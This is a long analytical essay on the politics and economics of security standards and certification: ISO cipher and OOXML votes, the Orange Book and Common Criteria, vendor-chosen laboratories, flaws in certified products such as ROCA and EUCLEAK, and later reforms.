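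The members of SC 27 had come to distrust the NSA. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reported that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all close American allies, suspected the agency of promoting Simon and Speck because it could break them. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters that his job was to secure standards, and that many people at the NSA thought theirs was to subvert them.

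Academic cryptographers on the national delegations turned what would have been a political quarrel over distrust into technical questions about rounds and security margins. The editors could have answered these questions but did not. Many national bodies have nobody who can assess a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. With 26 countries abstaining in the first ballot, a few delegations with the right expertise could decide the result.

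ISO's definition of consensus did help the ciphers' opponents, because the second ballot would have advanced the ciphers to the next stage on vote count alone. But the United States had used the same feature in 2003, when its single objection outweighed 19 approvals. The rule helps any objector with the knowledge and persistence to use it.

Simon and Speck were also easier to oppose because they were the only ciphers in their proposal, whereas Dual EC was in a long document with other generators. The editors' refusals lost the ciphers support that a more open designer might have kept. These differences suggest that SC 27 might still miss a weakness in a less conspicuous proposal from a more accommodating source.

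### Office Open XML and the late joiners

If a vote depends on who sits on the national committees, a company with a stake in the result has a reason to fill the seats with supporters. The best-known example at ISO is the vote on Office Open XML, the file format Microsoft developed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The case has no security outcome to measure, but it shows how membership can affect a vote.

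Microsoft first took the format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard and submitted it to ISO and IEC in December 2006. The submission went through a fast track, which skips the drafting stages and begins with a ballot of all national bodies. Opponents gathered more than 45,000 petition signatures, according to EDRi's *OOXML*, but petitions do not count in ISO ballots.

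Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* reproduces ISO's announcement of the first result, and ISO (2008) gives the second. A draft had to pass two tests, and abstentions counted in neither.

| Ballot | Participating members in favour (at least two-thirds needed) | All national votes against (no more than a quarter allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed both tests |
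| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed both tests |

In 2007 the draft won 17 of the 32 votes on the first test, five short of the 22 it needed. It failed the second by one vote. If one opponent had abstained, 17 of 68 votes would have been against, exactly the quarter allowed.

The two tests counted votes from very different groups. Of the 32 participating members, 15 (47%) voted against the format. The other countries voted 34 to 3 in favour, which brought the overall share against down to 26%. The second test is meant to protect a substantial minority, but here the least involved countries nearly cancelled out the objections of the most involved.

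A country can choose its voting class. LWN reported in 2007 that eleven countries had changed theirs at the last minute. The joint committee had 41 participating members by the end of the ballot, so eleven changes could decide the first test.

Similar things happened inside the national bodies. In Sweden, a group of firms, many of them business partners of Microsoft, joined the committee shortly before it voted and swung the vote in favour of the format. The Swedish institute annulled the vote, officially because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. ISO's thresholds could not have prevented this, because each national body decides how to reach its position and ISO counts only the result. An IETF chair can at least ask a hundred new arrivals to give technical reasons for their position.

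The first ballot had drawn 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to address them. They discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities, such as accessibility and date formats, and voted on the rest. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. ISO credits the revisions for the new result, and some countries probably did switch because of them. But delegates could not examine most of the issues in five days, so the second ballot is weak evidence that they had resolved the objections.

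## Common Criteria and who pays the evaluator

The main argument about the Common Criteria is over vendors choosing and paying the laboratories that examine their products. Under the Orange Book, the US government had examined products itself for free, but few vendors took up the offer. Commercial laboratories have since examined many more products. Critics say that vendors pick the laboratories that ask the fewest questions.

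### When the government did the testing

In the late 1960s, American military users began to share large computers, and some of them had no clearance for the secrets stored on the same machine. A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that the technology of the day could not reliably keep classified data from such users. The department paid contractors to develop secure systems during the 1970s, but towards the end of the decade it decided instead to publish criteria and grade commercial computer products against them. It set up a centre for this inside the NSA in 1981 and published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a participant's account of this history. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's software security programme.

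The Orange Book's classes depend largely on how a system controls access. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory control, the system labels every file and user and keeps secret information from people without clearance, even if the file's owner would let them see it. The table takes its requirements from the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998), which the NSA's evaluators wrote, and its count of completed evaluations from Lipner.

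| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Separates users from one another's data | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

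Some of these 76 evaluations covered successive versions of one product, and a few covered databases or network components. The centre completed at most six a year before 1994, when it completed 17.

The centre's staff had expected vendors to get their existing products evaluated at C2, add mandatory control to reach B1, and then build the highly secure systems that the military wanted. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a consulting firm. Commercial customers did not want mandatory control, and it proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment with secure email. In 1987 the government lowered its goal and required agencies that handled national security information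 to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations at C2 increased, since most vendors submitted their standard operating systems and agencies could hardly buy anything else.

#### Arguments about the wording

A 1982 draft of the Orange Book named an example product for each class, but the published version did not. The draft listed IBM's access-control product, RACF, as an example for C2. In 1984 the evaluators put RACF in C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would contain no data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much. A competing product included it and got C2.

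IBM could have foreseen that result from the text, but other requirements were much vaguer. C2 systems had to control access to "named objects", and it was unclear whether these included the channels programs use to pass messages to each other. Evaluators and vendors argued over such questions in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

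The evaluators also began to ask for detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required very little, arguing that they could not understand a product without them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use. According to the NSA's FAQ, vendors could comment on a proposed interpretation before it became official. Lipner reports that vendors found the process opaque and one-sided. His source is Jeremy Epstein, who took products through evaluation, so this is the vendors' view.

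#### A free service with a long wait

*Certification and Evaluation*, a critique by the Cambridge security researchers Anderson and Fuloria, reports that a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the Trusted Product Evaluation Program and that an evaluation often took two to three years. Certified products therefore lagged well behind the market. By 1998, the programme expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year, not counting the preliminary review or any wait for evaluators.

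The NSA did not charge for evaluations, but vendors had to write the documents, train the evaluators in how the product worked, and make their developers available to answer questions. By law, the programme could evaluate only products intended to protect classified information. It also accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes.

### Why testing moved to commercial laboratories

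Several European governments adopted joint criteria known as ITSEC, under which government laboratories handled only the highest levels. Commercial laboratories did the rest, paid by the vendor and supervised by a government agency. A company that wanted to sell evaluated products on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. The governments began to discuss a common scheme in the early 1990s and released the first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996. The scheme adopted the European practice of having vendors pay for evaluation. Anderson and Fuloria write that officials hoped to extend evaluation beyond defence, increase the number of evaluated products and reduce costs.

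The United States had been preparing for the same change. *NIST/NSA Formally Unveils Trust Technology Assessment Program* (Epstein, 1996) describes a September 1996 workshop where NIST and the NSA explained how they would license commercial laboratories for C2 evaluations. Each laboratory would have to pass an inspection that included an examination of its evaluators, and an NSA board would continue to review the results. Once there were enough laboratories, the NSA would stop accepting new C2 evaluations.

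The agencies could not say what an evaluation would cost. People in the audience estimated $300,000 for a simple product and $2 million or more for a typical complex one. A trial evaluation of Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix had already taken about six person-years. Several vendors said evaluation was worth nothing to them as long as government buyers kept obtaining waivers from the requirement to buy evaluated products.

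In 1997 the two agencies set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the American scheme, and the NSA took over its leadership in 2002. From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, with exceptions allowed case by case.

### From security target to certificate

GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the American scheme worked at the time. A vendor that wanted a certificate for a firewall first wrote a security target, which described the product, its operating environment, the security functions it was claimed to have, and the evaluation assurance level (EAL) the vendor wanted. The security target could follow a protection profile that a government agency or an industry group had written for all firewalls. This was optional in 2006, so a vendor could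 write its own requirements instead.

The company then chooses a laboratory and negotiates a price. American vendors had ten laboratories to choose from in 2006. New vendors spent about six months on average preparing the documents, because the laboratory would examine them along with the product. When the laboratory finds a flaw, the vendor can fix it or remove the faulty function from the evaluation. A firewall could therefore pass with a weak remote-administration feature that its certificate does not cover.

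The laboratory sends its evaluation report to the national scheme, which in the United States is NIAP. Government validators follow the evaluation, review the report, and publish a shorter one. Then the scheme issues the certificate and adds the product to a public list. The laboratory's full report stays private. Under the arrangement in force in 2006, the other member countries accepted certificates up to EAL4, so the company did not need to repeat the evaluation abroad. A new version of the firewall needed either another evaluation or a review of the changes.

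The levels describe how much work the evaluators did. At EAL1, they test the product against its specification and read the user guidance. At EAL4, they also independently search for obvious vulnerabilities. EAL7, the highest level, involves formal design methods and complete independent confirmation of the vendor's tests, according to GAO. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) counted 186 validated products, of which 176 were at EAL2, EAL3 or EAL4 and only two were at EAL7.

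Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that the laboratories were "testing the paperwork". This was an exaggeration, since even EAL1 requires independent tests of the product. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected more precisely that even the higher levels did not require anyone to review the code for bugs. The evaluators checked whether the code matched its specification.

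#### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate means the evaluators found that the product meets the claims in its security target. The US committee that sets policy for national security systems has warned that a place on the list does not by itself mean a product is secure. The claims may be modest. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Microsoft had Windows NT evaluated for workstations without disks, which were of little use except for connecting to another computer. A certificate also does not cover how a buyer installs the product. Ware's 1970 report recommended inspecting each installation separately, but the Common Criteria has no such step.

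FIPS 140, the American standard for encryption modules, also relies on laboratories that the vendor chooses and pays. One case under it shows that a narrow evaluation can leave out an important part of a product. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to store keys, passed at the highest level. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) explain in *How Certification Systems Fail* that the evaluation covered the hardware and its core software, but not the program that decided which keys a user could export.

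That program would export a 112-bit key only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key, so that no single employee could learn its value. But an employee could ask the device for two 56-bit keys and find each by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The program did not check that the two halves of a 112-bit key belonged together, so the employee could combine the two known keys into one, export the bank's other keys under it, and decrypt them. This takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ guesses, whereas guessing a 112-bit key directly could take 2¹¹². The tamper-resistant hardware worked as certified, but most customers did not know that the certificate covered only the hardware.

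#### The price

Published figures for the cost of an evaluation are old. GAO collected samples from American laboratories for EAL2 to EAL4, and none cost more than $350,000 or took longer than 25 months. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) reports the views of Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had once prepared products for evaluation at a security company. Smith cited studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000, and said that aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could double a product's development time.

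Smith also studied 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005 and found that only 30% of vendors had more than one product evaluated. About half of the vendors active since 2002 seemed to have dropped out, even after he allowed for mergers and bankruptcies. Buyers who need evaluated products therefore have fewer to choose from, and those products may be out of date. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the listed versions were not the latest.

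### The case against letting the vendor choose

Certification exists because sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Anderson and Fuloria explain this with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. A town has 100 cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, the cars left for sale are mostly bad, and the price falls towards $1,000. A trustworthy certificate would let the owners of good cars prove their quality and get a fair price.

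Certification works only if a certificate is easier to get for a good product than for a bad one. Anderson and Fuloria cite Ben Edelman's 2006 study of TRUSTe, a commercial seal for trustworthy websites. It found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites chosen at random. Dishonest operators had more to gain from the seal, and buying it cost them less than changing their behaviour.

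They argue that Common Criteria laboratories face a similar problem, because a vendor can choose the most lenient one. They compare this with school examinations in England, where competing companies sell exams and schools prefer the ones they think are easiest. Their best security example is the digital tachograph, a device that records how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that the French proposals were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own manufacturers and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government let the proposal through because challenging the evaluation would have damaged confidence in its own laboratories.

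Others had noticed the same behaviour. Shapiro told Route Fifty that a vendor who couldn't get what it wanted from one evaluator would walk "down the street to a second evaluator". Paller said that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than the American ones. Murdoch and colleagues add that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. These accounts all come from critics and from firms with an interest in the matter. A comparison of how often different laboratories fail similar products would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one.

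#### Has a laboratory ever lost its licence?

The governments that designed the Common Criteria knew about this risk and expected licensing to control it, because a national agency can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, even when people later found flaws in products it had passed. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012.

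There is still no well-known case of a government withdrawing a licence for poor work, although some governments have made the procedure more detailed. *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2025) sets out the rules of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A licence lasts two years, and ANSSI audits the laboratory before renewing it. If ANSSI finds a problem, the laboratory has a month to agree on a plan for correcting it or to show that ANSSI is wrong. If the problem is serious, ANSSI puts the laboratory under surveillance, a stage it added in 2021. If the laboratory doesn't correct the problem, ANSSI can narrow, suspend or withdraw the licence.

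ANSSI announces suspensions publicly but keeps surveillance confidential, so it may have disciplined laboratories without outsiders knowing. In March 2025 it added a criterion on the laboratory's impartiality. Yet it can also suspend a laboratory for having too little business, so a strict laboratory that drives away customers could put its licence at risk.

#### The PIN entry devices

Shops use PIN entry devices to read customers' bank cards and accept their PINs. Britain's banks had these devices evaluated against a protection profile that required tampering with a single device to cost a criminal at least $25,000. Cambridge researchers tested the two most common models and found both trivial to tamper with. Criminals had already been making similar attacks on one of them.

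Murdoch and colleagues tried to find out which laboratory had evaluated the devices, but APACS, the banks' trade association, had kept the name and the results confidential. A licensed laboratory had done the work, but nobody had sent its report to GCHQ, the British agency that certified products under the Common Criteria at the time. GCHQ disclaimed responsibility because the devices were "evaluated" and not "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers or cardholders would have understood. Some manufacturers described them as certified anyway. The laboratory could not lose its reputation because the public did not know its name, and GCHQ was unlikely to take away its licence.

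The banks had little reason to press for a stricter test, since they often told customers who disputed a payment that use of the correct PIN proved the customer had been careless or dishonest. Anderson and Fuloria blame this shift of liability for a 50% rise in British card fraud over three years, but offer no evidence that separates its effect from that of other causes, such as the growth of online shopping.

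The case provides little evidence of how well the Common Criteria works when everyone follows it, because the government's review never took place. It does support the argument about incentives, since a licensed laboratory that had no consequences to fear passed devices that fell far short of the target, and the agency responsible for the scheme did not stop the banks from using its name.

### An invented example: one firewall, two laboratories

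In a hypothetical case, a company needs a certificate for a new firewall, which has several flaws that a careful evaluator would find. Two laboratories charge the same fee, and buyers treat their certificates as equal.

| Cost to the vendor | Strict laboratory | Lenient laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Repairing the flaws it finds | $150,000 | $0 |
| Sales lost during the repairs | $200,000 | $0 |
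| Total | $600,000 | $250,000 |

The company saves $350,000 by going to the lenient laboratory, and its customers get a firewall with flaws in it.

Suppose there is a probability *p* that the government withdraws the lenient laboratory's licence during the evaluation and rejects its work. The company would have to start again at the strict laboratory for $600,000 and would lose another $400,000 in sales while it waited. The expected cost of the lenient laboratory is then $250,000 + *p* × $1,000,000, which exceeds $600,000 only if *p* is above 35%. With a 5% risk, the expected cost is $300,000, half the cost of the strict laboratory, so the company still chooses the lenient one.

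Governments are unlikely to withdraw laboratories' licences often enough to frighten vendors directly, but the laboratories have more to lose. Suppose leniency brings a laboratory ten extra customers a year, with a profit of $40,000 on each, and its licence is worth $4 million in future profits. Leniency then earns it $400,000 a year, which is no longer worth the risk once the yearly chance of losing the licence passes 10%. Above that point, the laboratory would have reason to be strict even though vendors would still prefer leniency. If that chance is zero, as the record so far suggests, leniency benefits both the laboratory and the vendor.

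The threat also depends on whether the government can recognise a lenient laboratory. A laboratory that finds no flaws may be careless, or the product may be good. Comparing laboratories over many evaluations would help distinguish the two. But GAO found that NIAP had not collected data on the flaws found and fixed in each evaluation, because non-disclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors prevented it. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed.

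### What the older system could not do

The best argument for commercial laboratories is how few vendors used the government's free service. The NSA's centre completed 76 evaluations in fifteen years. According to Jackson, evaluations under national and international schemes rose from 129 in 2004 to 240 in 2006. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 1,864 certificates from European laboratories by November 2017. These figures measure use, not whether the products were secure, but a test that hardly any vendor takes cannot protect many buyers. Even Murdoch and colleagues accept that the change to commercial laboratories had good economic reasons.

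Government testing also had faulty incentives, because the evaluators bore none of the cost of delays or of the documents they requested, and vendors could not choose another evaluator. A laboratory that competes for customers has reason to work quickly and explain its requirements clearly. Smith, who had been through evaluation on the vendor's side, told Jackson that the current system was not good "but it's better than nothing".

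Commercial laboratories did find faults. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved their product development. All these officials had an interest in defending the programme, and two or three fixes might be a small share of the flaws in a large product. Still, their accounts are evidence that vendors did not always get an easy pass. GAO concluded that nobody had measured whether the process was effective.

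National schemes also review the laboratories' reports, and an independent body inspects American laboratories every year. The reviews require enough qualified people. NIAP lost about ten validators in the 2005 fiscal year, and a new one took 12 to 24 months to train. In early 2006 it had 142 products in evaluation. NIAP slides from a period of shrinking budgets included a plan to charge fees for validation. In Sweden, the security firm atsec runs a private certification body accredited by the national authority, so a company can do the reviewing as well as the testing.

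Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it are separate questions, and the critics' evidence is mostly about who chooses. Ware's report assumed that the experts who tested a computer would work for the head of the agency that relied on it, and that the agency head would suffer if they missed something. In the payment industry, shops or cardholders often bear the losses but have no say in the test. Murdoch and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the level of certification. A vendor could still pay the fee if a buyer or a regulator assigned the laboratory.

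Anderson and Fuloria think competition between certifiers can work where buyers are powerful and bear the losses. Their example is industrial control equipment, for which the oil company Shell had agreed to promote one private certifier's tests in its purchasing requirements. ABB, which makes such equipment, funded Fuloria's research, and the paper advises against regulating the certifiers in that industry. Most cardholders, and most people who rely on a developer's claims about an AI model, have far less buying power than Shell.

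Shapiro told Route Fifty that evaluators should make all their evidence public, including the source code, so that anyone could repeat the work and expose a careless laboratory. This remedy does not depend on the buyer's power, but he admitted that it would not suit companies that keep their code secret, which in 2007 included most of the vendors seeking certificates.

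## How certified products fared and how Common Criteria was changed

GAO concluded in 2006 that nobody had measured whether Common Criteria evaluations worked. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic have since come closest to measuring this, by comparing thousands of certificates with public records of security flaws. Some of them had earlier helped discover ROCA, a serious flaw in certified chips, so they had reason to be sceptical.

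### Counting flaws in certified products

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected the public documents for 1,631 products with active certificates and 3,725 with archived ones. They then looked for the same products in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly reported flaws. Certificates and the database often name a product differently, so they wrote a program that required the same vendor and compatible version numbers, then scored how similar the names were. A certificate for version 5.1.2 could match a database record for version 5.1, because a flaw in one probably affects the other.

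Two of the researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates and found 89% of them correct. A stricter program would have made fewer mistakes but missed more products. Even with its looser matching, the program they used found a database record for only 684 certificates, 13% of the total.

The matches linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates to at least one known flaw. That is about 7% of all the certificates, and just over half of the 684 that had a record in the database. As a failure rate, the first figure is too low because most products had no record to match, and the second is probably too high because the database tends to list a product only after somebody reports a flaw in it.

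The 362 affected products had 3,114 flaws in total. The most common were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information, and the mix was similar to that in open-source software. About 41% of the flaws were already public when the product received its certificate. Vendors may have fixed these in the certified versions, but the published documents don't show whether they did.

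#### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

The researchers also tested whether products that had gone through a more demanding evaluation had fewer or milder flaws. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value here means stricter requirements go with fewer or milder flaws, and zero means no relationship.

| What the evaluation demanded more of | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
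|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Control of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| A procedure for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level had practically no relationship with the number of flaws, but products at higher levels tended to have less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationships with severity strong, but this overstates them, since a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation.

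Differences between products could produce these figures even if evaluation had no effect. For example, one certificate might cover a desktop operating system at EAL4 and another a simple one-way network link at EAL7. The operating system has far more code, and thousands of people look for flaws in it because millions use it. The network link would have fewer known flaws even if its evaluators had done nothing. Product differences can also hide a real benefit, if popular products get deeper evaluations and attract more researchers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, point out that a higher level indicates a more secure product only when both products claim the same security features, but the correlations mix products with very different claims.

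They also leave out smart cards, because the smart card industry rarely reports flaws to the database, which had only two distinct flaws for the whole category. Yet Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of trust* that smart cards account for 32% of all certificates and 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about most of the products that went through the deeper evaluations.

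The last row of the table shows that a count of reported flaws can be misleading. Vendors with a procedure for fixing flaws had slightly more of them on record, probably because they look for flaws and publish them. The 2023 study reports no positive relationships, but it tested only for negative ones. A test for a positive relationship would have passed the researchers' own threshold for this row.

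The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the certificate didn't cover. The researchers chose this because most buyers assume that a certificate covers the whole product. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect anything to the local network, so evaluators probably never tested the camera's network interface.

The table is weak evidence that deeper evaluation prevents some of the worst flaws. It doesn't show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones, because the researchers didn't compare the two.

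### ROCA and EUCLEAK

The two best-known failures in certified chips involved Infineon, a German company whose chips are in passports, bank cards and computers. In January 2017 researchers from Masaryk University and two partner organisations found that an Infineon software library generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the device. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 or higher.

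The certificates for the affected chips covered the faulty library and listed it by version number, whereas the problem with IBM's 4758 had been a narrow certificate. The researchers found the flaw by a method an evaluation laboratory could also have used. They generated many keys on the cards and studied their statistical properties, without taking a chip or its software apart.

Estonia had about 800,000 affected identity cards, which residents used to sign documents and access close to 5,000 public and private services. Infineon had known about the flaw since February, and an Austrian company sent a warning to EU governments in June. But the warning named the firm that had built a product around the chip instead of Infineon, so Estonian officials did not realise it concerned them until the researchers told them about the problem on 30 August. The Estonian Information System Authority concluded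 in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that both the vendors and the international warning system had failed it.

In November the police suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a contractor that worked on the repair, estimates that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, partly because the new ones would have needed certification. Estonia could instead update the cards' software over the internet, because their chips contained other encryption methods that were still sound. By the end of March 2018 people had renewed 494,000 cards, 95% of those in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government revoked the certificates on almost 300,000 others.

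The repair cost the authority €1,115,616, according to ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*, and the police demanded €20 million from the card manufacturer, Gemalto. The police later sued Gemalto for a penalty of about €300,000 for failing to warn them, as ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reported. These sums cover one small country, and the Estonian authority put the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more. Officials can upgrade the security technology on Estonia's new cards without replacing them, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*.

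The second flaw, EUCLEAK, lasted longer. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security firm, announced in September 2024 that another part of Infineon's library leaked information that could reveal a private key. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. According to a passage from Roche's paper that a reader posted on Schneier on Security (2024), the chips also went through nearly 30 reviews of smaller changes.

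These were fewer than 80 independent attempts to find the flaw. Makers of smart cards usually build on a chip that already has a certificate, and evaluators then accept much of the earlier work. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. A mistake in the first evaluation can therefore carry over into dozens of certificates. In their map of references between certificates, the certificate with the most dependent products was for an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw. They found 77 certified products that relied on it, directly or through another product.

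EUCLEAK is much harder to exploit than ROCA, because the attacker needs the device and expensive equipment. The most prominent affected product was the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. Its maker, Yubico, rated the problem as moderate in *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024), and Roche advised people to keep using their keys. Yubico does not allow updates to a key's internal software after manufacture, so owners can remove the flaw only by getting a new key. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that Yubico would decide on replacements case by case. There is no public estimate of the total cost.

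### Certificates that go out of date

Infineon already had a corrected library when Roche published, but as far as Roche knew it had not yet passed an evaluation, so customers could not yet get a version that was both repaired and certified. BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, later issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

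A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may hesitate to improve a certified product because a change breaks the certification, so flaws can stay in it longer than necessary. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 reports of maintenance, the lighter review for minor changes, on products in which someone had reported a flaw after certification. One included an instruction for users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another described fixes, made three years after certification, for three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Several listed the flaws as outside the certificate's scope, with the reasons only in a confidential document.

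Germany and the Netherlands have a partial remedy for products built in layers, such as an application on a smart card chip: they require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in the chain every 18 months. This limits the age of the evidence, but 18 months is a long time for a flaw that attackers already know about.

### An evaluator's list of failures

The researchers in Brno worked from published documents. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) draws on Patel's experience evaluating network and server products under the same scheme in a United States laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It sorts the problems that arise into nine classes.

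| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor includes parts it can't provide evidence for, or leaves out parts that customers rely on |
| Fit with the protection profile | The profile requires something the product lacks, such as local storage for audit records |
| Accuracy of claims | The security target lists twelve encryption options and the device offers nine |
| Evidence | The vendor's documents or the laboratory's records don't support the verdict |
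| Cryptography | The vendor can't explain how another company's chip generates random numbers |
| Test coverage | Evaluators test least where the product is hardest to test |
| Vulnerability analysis | Evaluators look for known flaws and assume an attacker with basic abilities, while buyers imagine a determined attack by experts |
| Instructions | An administrator who follows the manual can't reach the certified configuration, or loses it after a restart |
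| Drift | The vendor updates the product or an administrator changes a setting, and the certificate no longer applies |

Patel traces seven of the nine to decisions a vendor could have made differently, often years before the evaluation. For instance, the laboratory's tests are public, so a vendor could run them on its own product first. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the scheme, which gives evaluators limited time to look for unknown flaws and then certifies a fixed version.

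The paper draws on one person's experience at one laboratory and makes no claim about how often each failure happens. It is most useful for showing how an honest evaluation can produce a misleading certificate. For example, if an evaluator enters a wrong password and the device closes an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device refused, but not why. Anyone reviewing the result has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes, and the certificate doesn't distinguish this test from one with complete evidence.

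#### Products that keep changing, and products that learn

Drift becomes much worse when a vendor releases software daily or weekly, because an evaluation that takes months certifies a version that nobody uses any more. Customers of an online service also have no certified configuration to install, because the vendor runs the only copy and changes it constantly. Patel suggests certifying the process that produces each version and testing samples, or certifying a small core that rarely changes. Either approach would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and no national scheme has a workable version of either.

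AI components also undermine the assumption that a protection profile can list what a product should do and an evaluator can check each item. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can write out the list. Retraining changes the product, and its typical failures, such as errors on deliberately misleading inputs, have to be found by searching. Patel leaves open what a security requirement for an AI classifier should say and how a laboratory would test it.

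### What the governments changed

The largest reform changed which certificates countries accept from one another. Member governments had recognised certificates up to EAL4, even when vendors had written their own requirements. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* sets out the rules that replaced this on 8 September 2014. Governments now recognise certificates for products that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile. Otherwise, they recognise evaluations only up to EAL2, with or without requirements for fixing reported flaws.

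Vendors, laboratories and government agencies write collaborative profiles together, in international groups that each cover one type of product. The aim is for every firewall to face the same requirements, so that a vendor can't improve its chances by claiming less. But the vendors in these groups now help set the requirements for everyone, and a profile can suit particular manufacturers, as with the tachograph.

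The United States scheme went further by dropping assurance levels and adopting exact conformance, under which a product must meet every requirement in its profile and may claim nothing beyond it. Buyers can compare two certified firewalls more easily, but a vendor can't get credit for a deeper examination. A group can also raise the requirements for a whole class of products at once. In December 2023, corrected documents for version 3.0 of the network-device profile immediately replaced the previous version, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

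The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria wrote exact conformance into the international standard and added a part on how to specify the tests for each requirement. It kept the assurance levels, so countries can still use either method.

The European Union kept graded evaluations. Its scheme, the EUCC, opened to vendors in February 2025. It builds on an older agreement under which European governments accepted one another's certificates at higher levels. Certificate holders must monitor their products for new flaws and analyse the effect of any they find, which addresses some of the delays and omissions in the maintenance reports. According to EUR-Lex (2025), certificates may rely on protection profiles written under the previous edition until the end of 2027. The Brno researchers' website, sec-certs, lists an EUCC certificate for an Infineon security chip, with a number dated December 2025.

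#### Did the reforms help?

Nobody has published a comparison of how products fared before and after the 2014 change. The 2023 study pooled certificates from more than 25 years, and its findings partly support both the American and the European positions. The overall assurance level had almost no relationship with the number of flaws, which makes it a poor label for buyers and supports dropping it. But deeper vulnerability assessment was among the requirements most closely associated with milder flaws, and evaluations under American profiles assume only a basic attacker. If deeper assessment does lead to milder flaws, a useful part of evaluation was lost under exact conformance.

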